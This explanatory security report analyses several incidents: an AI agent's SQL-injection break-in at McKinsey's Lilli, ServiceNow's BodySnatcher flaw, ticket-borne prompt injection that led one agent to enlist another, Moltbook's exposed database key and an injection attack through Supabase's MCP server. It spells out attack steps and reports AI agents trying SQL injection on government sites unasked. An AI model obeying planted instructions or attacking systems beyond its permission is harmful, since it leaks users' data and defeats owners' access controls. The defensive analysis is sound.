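Suppose a website saves its visitors' searches. A visitor looks up steel, and her browser sends the JSON text `{"topic": "steel"}`, in which `topic` is the field name, or key, and `steel` is the value. The website's program writes this statement:

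```
INSERT INTO searches (topic) VALUES ($1)
```

The placeholder `$1` stands for the value. *Passing parameters to SQL queries*, in the documentation for Psycopg, a Python library for PostgreSQL databases, explains that the query and its parameters go to the server separately. The value therefore can't alter the statement. If a visitor searches for a fragment of SQL, the database saves it as a search term.

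The field name went into the statement itself. A placeholder can't replace it, because the database has to know which column the statement refers to before it can process any values. When Bobal (2025) asked on a PostgreSQL mailing list why a placeholder had not worked for a column name, another member replied, "Structure must be known at parse time." A programmer who wants the same code to save topics, languages and regions may therefore copy the field names from the request. If someone then sends `{"colour": "steel"}`, the program writes:

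```
INSERT INTO searches (colour) VALUES ($1)
```

The caller has now changed the statement. In this example the only result is an error, because the table has no such column. But the database interprets anything in that position as SQL, so a caller who knows the rest of the statement can write a field name that changes what the statement does.

The program can prevent this by comparing each field name with a list of permitted ones and rejecting the rest. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* includes such allow-lists among its main defences. The mistake is easy to overlook in a code review because, as one commenter on Hacker News pointed out, parameterised values next to copied keys look safe.

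### What the error messages revealed

CodeWall has not published the agent's requests or the errors it received. In the toy example, a caller could learn the following from three errors:

| Change to the request | Error message | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| The field name is `colour` | Table `searches` has no column `colour` | The program copies field names into the statement, and the table is called `searches` |
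| The field name contains a stray punctuation mark | Syntax error, with the nearby part of the statement | What comes after the field name |
| The field name is `created` and the value is `steel` | Column `created` requires a date | The column exists and holds dates |

Each message helps the programmer who has to fix the website. If the program logged these details privately and returned only a notice that the field name was invalid, an honest caller could still correct a typo, and an attacker would learn much less about the database.

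CodeWall calls the fifteen attempts "blind", meaning that the response doesn't show the query's result. The attacker has to infer the data, often one yes-or-no question at a time, which is slow. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, therefore doubted that CodeWall's post gave enough detail to support its claim of full access in two hours and fifteen attempts. He suggested that the agent may have used the errors to find the flaw and a slower method to extract data afterwards.

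Lilli's error messages may have leaked internal data as well as facts about the query. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, CodeWall's post about another consulting firm, describes an endpoint that returned the results of database queries inside its error messages. The post says the attack will look familiar to readers of the McKinsey account.

### What CodeWall says it could reach

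Some of the precise totals in CodeWall's post are less clear than they look. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, which drew on a person close to McKinsey as well as on CodeWall, gives a narrower account of the files.

| CodeWall's figure | Qualification |
|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages, in plain text | CodeWall doesn't say how many the agent retrieved |
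| 728,000 files | The Financial Times describes a list of file names; its source said the files were in separate storage and "never at risk" |
| 57,000 user accounts | This exceeds the number of employees, so it may include people who have left |
| 95 model configurations, covering 12 types of model | Later accounts often call these 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall's total covers prompts and model configurations together |
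| 3.68 million document chunks | CodeWall describes these as the whole knowledge base behind Lilli's answers |

An outsider may still have been able to read the files' contents even though the files were stored separately. A RAG system keeps chunks of text from its documents so that it can search them, and those chunks can be exposed even when the original files are safe. CodeWall doesn't say how much the chunks overlapped with the 728,000 files.

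Some retellings exaggerate CodeWall's claims. An article by the consulting firm Milliman describes the agent "pulling out" all 46.5 million messages and the credentials of 57,000 users. CodeWall claimed access to the messages and accounts, but did not mention taking users' passwords or tokens.

### Changing the system prompts

CodeWall reported that any logged-in user of Bain's platform could read its system prompt, which ran to 18,621 characters and included the firm's methods for producing reports. Reading such a prompt shows an outsider how the assistant works without changing how it behaves. CodeWall says the agent could have changed McKinsey's prompts as well as read them.

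If someone had altered a prompt in Lilli's database, the change would have affected every consultant whose requests used that prompt, once the program loaded the new version. CodeWall says the edit would have taken one `UPDATE` statement, the SQL command for changing stored records, in a single web request. It would not have required a software release, so McKinsey's checks on new software might not have caught it.

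For example, an intruder could tell the model to play down a certain kind of risk whenever a consultant asked about an acquisition. The consultant would have little reason to suspect a fluent answer from her employer's own tool. CodeWall also suggests that an intruder could remove the rules telling the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents, or make it slip confidential information into text that consultants might paste into client documents. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) therefore treats writable prompts as a threat to the integrity of a company's decisions, as well as a way to lose confidential data.

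CodeWall doesn't claim to have altered a prompt. The endpoint saved searches, so its database account must have been able to write to at least one table, but the claim that the account could also write to the prompts comes only from CodeWall. If it could, it had far more access than a search log requires. In *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, Choda (2026) argues that giving the search endpoint a separate account with no access to the prompts would have limited the damage even with the injection flaw.

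According to CodeWall, a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a database can record every change and a company can keep earlier versions of its prompts. Nobody outside McKinsey knows whether Lilli had either safeguard.

### How far the evidence goes

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the firm "promptly confirmed the vulnerability and fixed the issue within hours". CodeWall's timeline is compatible with this. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey's head of security replied, and the firm closed the unauthenticated endpoints, blocked public access to the documentation and took a development environment offline.

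In its statement, McKinsey adds that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. This does not contradict CodeWall's main claim. McKinsey does not say how much data was accessible, or mention employees' records or the system prompts. The strength of the finding depends on how much activity Lilli logged, which McKinsey has not disclosed.

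Kiledjian thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had proved. CodeWall's post includes no screenshots or copies of the requests, and it doesn't clearly distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it read and data it copied. For example, an agent could count 46.5 million rows in a table without reading any messages. CodeWall told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to access files once it discovered the problems, which would be consistent with it copying little data even if much was exposed.

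CodeWall also had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. Its founder, Paul Price, was its only employee, and the post ends by inviting companies to try CodeWall's testing service. The company has since raised $4 million, and SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* cites the McKinsey intrusion as a demonstration of the product. Price wrote on Hacker News that a language model had drafted most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings, so the published figures may contain any mistakes the agent made.

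In the post's favour, Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's security team had proofread and amended it before publication. If so, McKinsey could have objected to any obvious fabrication, but its review did not amount to endorsing the numbers. The other consulting firms that CodeWall tested challenged its claims. Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group*, a summary of press reports, says Bain disputed CodeWall's description of the scope. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) said the flaw affected only an isolated store of anonymised, public data, whereas CodeWall had listed employees' names and senior partners' pay.

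Better evidence was available in a similar case in June 2026, when an agent built by the security company Wiz got into an internal work-tracking system at the data company Snowflake. Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira*, reports that Snowflake used detailed audit logs to verify that only Wiz had exploited the flaw, which had existed for just five days. McKinsey has not said how long Lilli's endpoints were open. As of late September, Choda had found no report of malicious use and no independent check of CodeWall's figures.

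### An old flaw in front of an AI system

The OECD's database of AI incidents includes the case because one AI system attacked another (*AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data*, 2026). Several security specialists thought the AI label was misleading. "This wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core," Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, commented in The Stack. D'Angelo reached much the same conclusion in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, although his company also sells security testing for AI applications.

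They are right about how the agent got in. A hotel-booking website could have the same open endpoints, copied field names and missing ownership checks, and the agent never had to deceive Lilli's language model. For D'Angelo, the AI-specific part was the damage an intruder could do afterwards.

Lilli's database was unusually revealing because it held the questions consultants had typed, and a question about a possible merger can disclose a client's plans before anyone has written a report. The database also stored prompts, so an intruder who could edit them could alter Lilli's advice. Editing a table of hotel prices in a conventional database also changes what a program tells its users, but the hotel can check a suspicious price against the correct one. There may be no correct version of a language model's advice to check for slant.

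The AI attacker's contribution is harder to establish. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools, outside testers and OWASP ZAP, a widely used free scanner, had all missed the flaw, the first two for more than two years. Most such scanners test the values in a request but not the field names. But this wasn't a controlled comparison. CodeWall hasn't published its ZAP settings, earlier testers may have examined a version of Lilli that was closed to the internet, and no human expert was given the same two hours with the same target.

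The agent's most plausible advantage was its ability to interpret an unfamiliar error and choose its next request accordingly, as an office assistant does when it corrects a rejected call to a calendar. Price put the cost of the work at $20 in model usage, so an attacker could afford to examine hundreds of endpoints that might all turn out to be secure.

The agent was less independent than CodeWall's post suggests. The post says the agent proposed McKinsey as a target, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public policies on reporting security flaws. He regarded McKinsey's policy as permission to test. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) says the policy invites tests of "designated" systems, and Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli's production systems were among them.

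CodeWall then gave the agent the response to its McKinsey post and asked who was likely to have similar problems. The agent suggested BCG, reasoning that rival consulting firms were building similar platforms at about the same time. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, the agent found public documentation for 372 endpoints, one of which ran database queries for anyone who sent them. At Bain, it found a username and password in a file that the website sent to every visitor's browser, a mistake that CodeWall admits any scanner could have flagged. Neither break-in required the kind of reasoning that CodeWall credits the agent with at McKinsey, so much of the agent's success may have come from checking many places.

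Agents may also attempt such attacks when nobody has asked for a security test. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents appear to have tried SQL injection against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada while looking for public data. Researchers linked some of the agents to OpenAI.

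## An internal function reached from outside: ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw

At McKinsey, CodeWall's agent found endpoints that required no login. ServiceNow, whose cloud platform many large companies use for IT support and other internal requests, did require a login for its new API for running AI agents. But an older chatbot API could reach the same function, and it accepted callers without a ServiceNow account.

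Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, reported the flaw to ServiceNow in October 2025. He had found that an outsider could get an AI agent to create a new administrator account. The outsider needed only an administrator's email address and a secret that was the same in every customer's installation. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is tracked as CVE-2025-12420.

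### A chatbot, a layer of agents and an adapter

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, runs fixed workflows called topics. Suppose an employee types that her laptop is broken and she needs another. The chatbot matches her message to the topic for ordering hardware, which takes her through steps a developer wrote. She can phrase the request however she likes, but the chatbot can't do anything the topic doesn't include.

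The Virtual Agent API lets her do this from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Every outside chat program sends its messages to the same endpoint. ServiceNow keeps a configuration record, called a provider, for each program, which specifies how to check and translate its messages. The program first proves its own identity, for example with a fixed secret. According to a ServiceNow Q&A page, the program then sends the user's email address, and ServiceNow can link the conversation to the account with that address.

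This is reasonable if only Slack knows Slack's secret, because ServiceNow can then rely on Slack having already made the employee log in. An email address from anyone else doesn't prove who sent the request, since most people's work addresses are easy to find or guess.

The outside program can also choose the workflow. ServiceNow's *Virtual Agent API features* describes how another company's bot can work out what the user wants and trigger the matching topic.

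ServiceNow later added AI agents that plan their own steps, under the product name Now Assist. It also added an API that let other companies' agents give tasks to the Now Assist agents through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Callers needed a ServiceNow account to use this API. AppOmni found that the API was only an adapter that rewrote each request as a chatbot message and put it in the older chatbot's queue.

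The rewritten message named an internal topic for running agents. This topic created a plan, had a second workflow divide the objective into smaller tasks, and ran an agent on each. Costello inferred some of these steps from function names, because ServiceNow had hidden parts of the code.

### Four weaknesses that did little on their own

When ServiceNow extended the older API to AI agents, it added new providers that introduced the first two weaknesses in the table. The other two were in the agent software.

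| Weakness | What it allowed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The new providers had the same secret in every customer's installation | Anyone who knew the secret could send messages to any customer's chatbot | The chatbot still treated the sender as an unknown outsider |
| The new providers accepted an email address as proof of identity | A caller with the secret could talk to the chatbot as any employee | Ordinary topics perform fixed tasks, and the replies went to an address the caller didn't control |
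| An internal topic could run any active agent | A caller could run an agent that nobody had deployed | The agent had only the permissions of the user who ran it |
| A preinstalled agent could create records in any table | An administrator could use it to add users or grant roles | An administrator could do this without the agent |

Even with the first two weaknesses combined, AppOmni considered the risk "relatively minimal". The best attack Costello found at that stage was a kind of phishing. An undocumented option passed a message to a human support worker, so an outsider could write in an administrator's name and request an account for a new contractor. If the support worker replied with a question, the outsider wouldn't see it. The risk may have been greater at companies that had built topics for sensitive tasks, since an outsider could have started those too.

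### From an email address to an administrator's account

Together, the four weaknesses let an outsider take over an installation:

1. The attacker sends a message to the older API with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. ServiceNow links the conversation to the administrator's account.
2. The message names the internal topic and the preinstalled agent, and gives the agent two tasks: create a user, then make that user an administrator.
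3. The agent prepares the new user's record and asks for confirmation. The attacker can't see the question, but waits a few seconds and sends an approval.
4. The agent asks again before granting the role, and the attacker approves again.
5. The attacker sets a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logs in.

The ability to create records was enough because ServiceNow stores users and their roles as records in tables. An agent that can add a row to any table can therefore create a user and give it the administrator role.

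The attacker also had to know the internal identifiers of the topic, the agent and the administrator role. ServiceNow shipped the same three identifiers in every installation, so anyone with administrator access to one installation could look them up and use them against another. The code containing the topic's identifier was hidden, but ServiceNow let other scripts read the values inside it. Costello printed about a thousand of these values with a one-line script.

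The new user's identifier was a harder problem, because ServiceNow generated it during the attack and sent it only in replies that the attacker couldn't read. Costello solved this by sending one message that told the agent to create the user and then assign it the role. The agent kept the identifier in its context between the two steps, so the attacker didn't need to see it.

ServiceNow had set the agent's record-creating tool to "supervised" mode, in which a person must approve each action. Human approval offers little protection if the system can't tell who is giving it, and here it didn't help because ServiceNow had already accepted the attacker as the administrator. The approval request went into the conversation, where the attacker answered it.

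Requiring employees to log in through the company's single sign-on system would not have been a reliable defence either. As AppOmni points out, the attacker could have told the agent to re-enable direct login. The attacker could also have skipped the login page by having the agent create an API endpoint that required no authentication.

### One function, two entrances

The A2A API's login correctly turned away callers without an account, but it protected only one route to the internal function that ran agents. The older API exposed that function through abstraction leakage. It put messages in the same queue, and a message that named the internal topic could start an agent without passing the A2A login.

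The flaw would have been easy to miss when testing either API separately. The A2A API would have rejected a tester without an account, while testing the chatbot API before ServiceNow added agents would have revealed only a way to run fixed workflows, most of them harmless. The danger appeared when ServiceNow added a far more powerful workflow to a system that already had a less secure way in.

Developers write adapters to avoid building and maintaining a second queue. But a function placed behind an existing queue can be reached through all of that queue's entry points. Developers then have to put the permission check in the function itself or repeat it at every entry point, including any added later.

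ServiceNow had tried to keep the internal topic private by showing a security error to customers who opened it in the company's workflow editor. The error hid the topic's design but did not restrict who could run it.

The internal topic could run any active agent, even one that hadn't been deployed, provided the user had the necessary permissions. According to AppOmni, people generally believed that an agent could run outside testing only after someone had deployed it to a channel, such as a chat window, with Now Assist turned on. A company that had installed the agent software but deployed nothing could still have been exposed through the preinstalled agent.

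ServiceNow supplied that agent as an example with the software. In an article on AI security, ServiceNow says it limits its agents' data access "to what’s essential". It is hard to see why a demonstration agent needed to create records in every table.

Unused agents are therefore part of the attack surface. Costello told TechInformed, a technology news site, that a flaw like this turns every agent "(active, dormant, and/or unused)" into a potential weapon. But in his technical account, the route he found worked only for active agents. ServiceNow's management software labels agents "dormant" if they are still active but nobody has used them for more than 90 days. These are the ones to look for, because an administrator may have forgotten them and can switch them off without disrupting anyone's work.

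### Severity, dates and evidence

ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after Costello reported it, but more than ten weeks passed before the public record appeared:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | Costello reports the flaw, and ServiceNow acknowledges the report |
| 28 October 2025 | ServiceNow reserves a CVE number |
| 30 October 2025 | ServiceNow updates most of the installations it hosts and emails customers |
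| 12 January 2026 | ServiceNow publishes the CVE record |

ServiceNow put its advisory on a website that only customers could read in October, The Stack reported. The company told Costello that it had delayed the CVE record to give customers who ran the software on their own machines time to install the update. The record came out two days before AppOmni planned to publish its findings. Delaying a record protects customers who are slow to update, but this delay also left outside researchers without public notice of the flaw for weeks.

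MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is in the critical range. ServiceNow supplied the score itself and rated the attack as simple to carry out over a network, with no account and no action by the victim.

ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". This label describes the preinstalled agent well, but barely covers the shared secret or the use of an email address as proof of identity. A security team that searched the catalogue only for authentication failures could miss the flaw.

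The evidence for BodySnatcher is much stronger than the evidence for CodeWall's report on Lilli. ServiceNow confirmed that someone without an account could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. It also credited Costello and named the affected versions. Its description doesn't mention AI agents or the new administrator account. Those details come from AppOmni's demonstration, but they are compatible with ServiceNow's description, since someone impersonating an administrator could normally create another administrator account.

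AppOmni's broader claims need more caution. It calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date" without comparing it with others, and it sells a product for monitoring ServiceNow's agents. It also says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications. This suggests that the software is common in large companies, but AppOmni's customers aren't a representative sample. AppOmni summarizes the attack as needing "only an email address", but the attacker also needed the shared secret.

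Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. ServiceNow said in January that it was "unaware of this issue being exploited in the wild against customer instances" (quoted in Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 January.

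However, an attack could have been hard to recognise. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether someone has impersonated the user, so an intruder's messages would appear under the administrator's name. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar IP address in the transaction logs or a new account with an email address outside the company.

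### What the repair changed

ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the preinstalled agent from customers' installations. Customers with installations hosted by ServiceNow didn't have to do anything. Costello told The Stack that customers of such services mostly have to rely on the vendor to fix a flaw of this kind.

These changes blocked the attack he had demonstrated. He warned that customers could recreate the problem by building a powerful agent and connecting it to a provider that accepted an email address as proof of identity. Giving each customer a different secret would limit the damage from a leak to one installation, but anyone who obtained that secret could still impersonate the customer's employees. AppOmni therefore recommends requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app, when a provider links an outside user to an account. Administrators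 can't do this just by changing a setting, because the script that links the accounts must also perform the check.

According to documentation that ServiceNow updated in September 2026, outside agents now need OAuth or an API key to discover or run an agent through the A2A entrance. An administrator can choose whether to allow third-party access, and must register the address that receives delayed replies. In a post on ServiceNow's website, Yogesh Shinde describes a separate switch for each agent in version 6.0 of the software. An administrator who turns off third-party access for an agent should still check whether the setting also applies to the chatbot API, since a control on the A2A entrance would not have stopped BodySnatcher.

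ServiceNow has since fixed other serious flaws in the same platform. In August 2026, the technology news site Techzine reported four, three of them critical and in the layer on which ServiceNow builds its agents. One let an outsider without an account create or change data and gain extra privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government-backed catalogue, attributes this flaw to improper access control, but Techzine describes it as code injection, so it is unclear how closely it resembles BodySnatcher. ServiceNow said it knew of no exploitation.

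### A ticket that made one agent enlist another

In BodySnatcher, the attacker posed as the agent's user and gave it orders directly, so the attack did not involve prompt injection. In separate research published in November 2025, Costello showed that an ordinary employee could influence an administrator's agents by writing instructions in a support ticket. Even if the agent that read the ticket was not powerful, it could enlist one that was more powerful.

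ServiceNow's agents can pass work to one another through a feature called agent discovery. When an agent can't finish a task, a coordinating program looks for a more suitable one. As AppOmni explains, this depended on three conditions, all of which the default settings met:

- The language model had to support discovery, as both models that ServiceNow offered for these conversations did.
- The agents had to be on the same team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that customers deployed to the same chat assistant.
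- The agents had to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked them so when a customer published them.

For his main test, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised support tickets. The other was the record-management agent that later featured in BodySnatcher. He then created an employee account that could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's.

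The employee submitted a ticket and, in its description, instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into hers. An agent that couldn't do this itself was to find others that could. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it enlisted the record-management agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the employee's ticket, where she could read them.

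The copying worked because the agents had the permissions of the administrator who started the task. ServiceNow's access rules correctly stopped the employee from opening the restricted ticket and allowed the administrator to open it. The agents were confused deputies, using the administrator's authority to carry out the employee's instructions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

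In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records. These tests show that the attack was possible, but not how reliably it worked, because AppOmni didn't publish a success rate. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents and lists AppOmni's work as risk research, not as an incident.

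### Intended behaviour or a vulnerability

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed and did not treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. It clarified its documentation about the risks and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers and credited him with the finding. The feature was still on by default when the article appeared in early 2026.

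The argument for the design is that specialised agents working together can do more than a single general agent. One might read a ticket, another look up the customer and a third update the record. If each had to work alone, ServiceNow's customers would have to connect them themselves or give one agent every tool. ServiceNow can also point out that customers control the relevant settings and that no agent exceeded the permissions of the person using it.

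Costello replied that collaboration between agents should be off until a customer turns it on. "These settings are easy to overlook," he told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site. AppOmni found that administrators often didn't realise ServiceNow had put their agents on the same team.

His argument for changing the default is persuasive. A customer has hardly accepted a risk that arose automatically when it published two agents. The permissions argument also doesn't account for the test, in which an employee read a ticket that the company's own rules barred her from seeing. But making the feature optional wouldn't protect the companies that turned it on, which would probably be the ones that relied on agents most.

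Costello told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to involve a human, but acknowledged that this would undermine the automation customers were paying for. AppOmni recommends requiring approval only for tools that can do serious harm, such as those that change records or send email. Supervision is more useful here than it was against BodySnatcher, because the request for approval goes to the real administrator. If she asked the agent to categorise a ticket and it proposes copying text from a different one, she may notice.

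ServiceNow has a system setting, off by default, that makes any agent with at least one autonomous tool run all its tools autonomously. If an administrator turns it on, even supervised tools can run without approval.

AppOmni also advises customers to put agents on separate teams by task. A malicious ticket could still mislead the agent that reads it, but that agent could not use another agent to change records. Customers would lose some of the flexibility ServiceNow designed into the feature, though an agent that only sorts tickets may rarely need it.

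## Keys that granted more than their holders knew: Moltbook, Supabase and Google

ServiceNow's agents took their permissions from the person using them. Many programs instead identify themselves with an API key, a fixed string they send with every request. The service determines what the key permits when the request arrives, so the same key may give access to one record or an entire database, depending on settings the key's holder can't see. Between May 2025 and February 2026, security researchers described four cases in which such settings exposed private data. Two of them involved agents that read a stranger's instructions.

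### One key, one row or four

Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, automatically provides an API for each one. An app's web page can then query the database directly, so the developer doesn't have to write a program to connect them. Supabase's *API keys* describes two main kinds of key. The publishable key goes into web pages and mobile apps, where anyone can copy it. The secret key must stay on the developer's own servers.

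Publishing a key is safe only if the database limits what it can reach. PostgreSQL does this with row-level security, a feature that lets a developer attach a condition to a table so that a query returns only the rows that meet it. Suppose a clinic keeps its appointments in a table with four rows. Ana signs in, and the clinic's app uses the publishable key to request all appointments:

| Patient | Appointment | Returned with row-level security on | Returned with it off |
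|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday, physiotherapy | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Monday, blood test | No | Yes |
| Chloe | Tuesday, psychiatry | No | Yes |
| Dev | Friday, X-ray | No | Yes |

The developer has written a policy for signed-in users with the condition `auth.uid() = user_id`, which compares the user's identifier with the one stored in each row. Ana gets one row if row-level security is on, but all four if it is off, because PostgreSQL then ignores the policy. The key and the request are identical in both cases, and both responses report success. A developer can also miss during testing that row-level security is off if she has entered only her own appointments, because she gets the same result either way.

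The publishable key identifies the app, and Ana's sign-in identifies her. Supabase uses both to assign a database role, and the policies apply to that role. A visitor who has the publishable key but hasn't signed in gets the role `anon`. The clinic's policy doesn't cover that role, so the API returns an empty list. A request with the secret key gets the role `service_role`, which is exempt from every policy, so the API returns all four rows whether row-level security is on or off.

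Before applying any policy, PostgreSQL checks whether the role has a grant, meaning permission to use the table at all. For years this check stopped very little, because Supabase's default settings gave all three roles permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the `public` schema, the standard group of tables (Supabase, 2026). If a developer created a table there and forgot to enable row-level security, anyone with the publishable key could do all four.

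### Moltbook's public key

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, became popular in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that he had written none of the code and that AI had built the site from his design, a practice called vibe coding. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found its publishable Supabase key in the JavaScript that every browser downloads.

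Supabase designed the key to be exposed there, so finding it was no cause for alarm. The researchers then used it to request the names and API keys of three agents. Row-level security should have produced an empty list or an error, but the database returned the agents' API keys.

To find more tables, the researchers queried ones that didn't exist, and the error messages suggested the names of real ones. They also used GraphQL, another way to query Supabase databases, which can return a description of the database's structure. Together, these methods exposed about 4.75 million records. Unlike CodeWall's agent at McKinsey, the researchers needed no injection flaw, because Moltbook's API accepted ordinary queries.

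Wiz counted 1.5 million agent tokens. Each token gave full control of one agent's Moltbook account but was not a key to outside services such as OpenAI's. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents, and anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script.

Reports differ on how many email addresses were exposed. Wiz gives a total of 35,000, Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* and SecurityBrief Asia give about 30,000, and Neowin's headline gave "over 20,000". Wiz describes one table with over 17,000 owners and another with 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a planned developer product. Those add up to more than 46,000, so Wiz's total may exclude duplicates or owners with no address on file. The press figure of 30,000 is close to the sign-up list alone.

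The researchers also found 4,060 private conversations between agents. Each conversation can contain several messages, though some reports describe the whole set as a few thousand messages. This was the smallest of the three datasets but perhaps the most damaging, because some conversations contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. Anyone who copied a key could have run up charges on its owner's OpenAI account, which was separate from Moltbook.

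### Why writing mattered more than reading

Anyone with Moltbook's key could also change the site's data. After Moltbook blocked access to its most sensitive tables, Wiz found it could still edit posts, and replaced the title and text of a live post with a notice about the test. Wiz published the request and a picture of the altered post, which is firmer evidence than CodeWall offered for its claim that it could rewrite Lilli's prompts.

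Because Moltbook's readers were agents, an attacker could have added a prompt injection to an already popular post and reached many of them at once, without an account or any votes. The consequences would have depended on what each owner had connected to their agent. An agent with access only to Moltbook might have repeated the text in its own posts, while one that could also read its owner's email might have sent messages to the attacker. Wiz's test showed that outsiders could plant such text, but not how many agents would have obeyed it, because Wiz's notice contained no instructions for agents.

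Moltbook closed the last of the exposed tables just under three hours after Wiz's report, in the fourth round of fixes. After the earlier rounds, Wiz kept finding another table or operation still open, because developers set row-level security for each table separately. Closing the tables would not have cancelled tokens someone had already copied, and Wiz's timeline includes no step for replacing the tokens. Wiz deleted its own copies, but security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had independently discovered the same flaw.

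Supabase had already begun to change its defaults. In January, Supabase (2026) acknowledged that row-level security can be complex for developers new to it. On 26 January, five days before Wiz contacted Moltbook, Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) announced that new projects would no longer have GraphQL enabled by default. Supabase then scheduled another change for March and April that would stop the public key from fetching a full description of a project's API. These changes make tables harder to find but do not protect them, and an outsider could easily guess that a social network for agents has a table called `agents`.

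In April 2026, Supabase announced a change that deals with the more serious problem. New tables are unreachable through the API until the developer explicitly grants access. This became the default for new projects in a rollout scheduled to begin on 30 May, and Supabase plans to apply it to existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their grants, so a site built like Moltbook before the change would remain exposed until its developer turned on row-level security.

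Under the new default, when a grant is missing, the API's error message includes the SQL command that would add it. Supabase includes the command partly so that AI coding tools can correct their own mistakes. In Supabase's example, the command gives read access to `anon`, the role available to anyone with the public key. A coding agent that runs it without also turning on row-level security will make the app work, but will also make the whole table public. Supabase therefore tells developers to add the grant, turn on row-level security and write the policies together.

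### A support ticket that reached a private table

Correct policies don't help when an agent uses a role that is exempt from them. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis described an attack of this kind on Supabase's MCP server, which lets an agent query and change a developer's database. Willison (2025), in *6th July 2025*, quotes the main parts. The scenario involves a business that keeps customers' support tickets in one table, `support_messages`, and credentials for other services in a private table, `integration_tokens`. The data moves from one to the other as follows:

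1. A customer submits a ticket. Its text includes instructions addressed to the coding agent, telling it to read `integration_tokens` and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent queries `support_messages` as `service_role`. The customer's text enters the model's context with the rest of the results.
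4. The model follows the instructions and writes a query for `integration_tokens`. The database returns every row, because no policy applies to this role.
5. The model writes another query, which inserts the credentials into `support_messages` as a reply.
6. The customer opens her ticket and reads them.

The attack could work even with row-level security on throughout, which would stop the customer from opening the private table but correctly let her read replies to her own ticket. The agent, like ServiceNow's ticket-reading agents, is a confused deputy, and it moves the credentials from the private table to one she can read.

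Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that may contain malicious instructions, and a way to send data to the attacker. Users often create it by connecting several MCP servers to one agent. Here, a single server provided all three, and the attacker used the support ticket both to deliver the instructions and to receive the data.

### What Supabase accepted, and what it changed

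In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase acknowledges that an agent connected to a live database without further safeguards may leak data, and that this can happen with any database or API that a language model can call repeatedly. Supabase knew of no customer whose data had leaked this way. That is somewhat reassuring, but a leak might be hard to notice because the queries would come from the developer's own agent with a valid credential.

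Supabase objected to the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security, but conceded that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The disagreement is mostly about wording. MCP leaves the policies on, but by Supabase's own account of its keys, they never apply to `service_role`, so a customer's credentials can still appear in a stranger's ticket.

As an initial defence, Supabase wrapped query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands in the data. It also experimented with using a second model to detect dangerous text. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to deceive, and concluded that its guardrails reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a business and its customers.

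Supabase describes a very similar ticket attack in the MCP server's current documentation and recommends several safeguards. None of them covers every route:

| Safeguard | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Runs queries as a database user that can't write, and disables tools that make changes | The agent can still read private data, and a tool from another server may send it out |
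| Project scoping | Limits the server to one project | The tickets and the private table may be in the same project |
| Feature groups | Lets the developer disable whole categories of tools | The database tools are enough for the attack |
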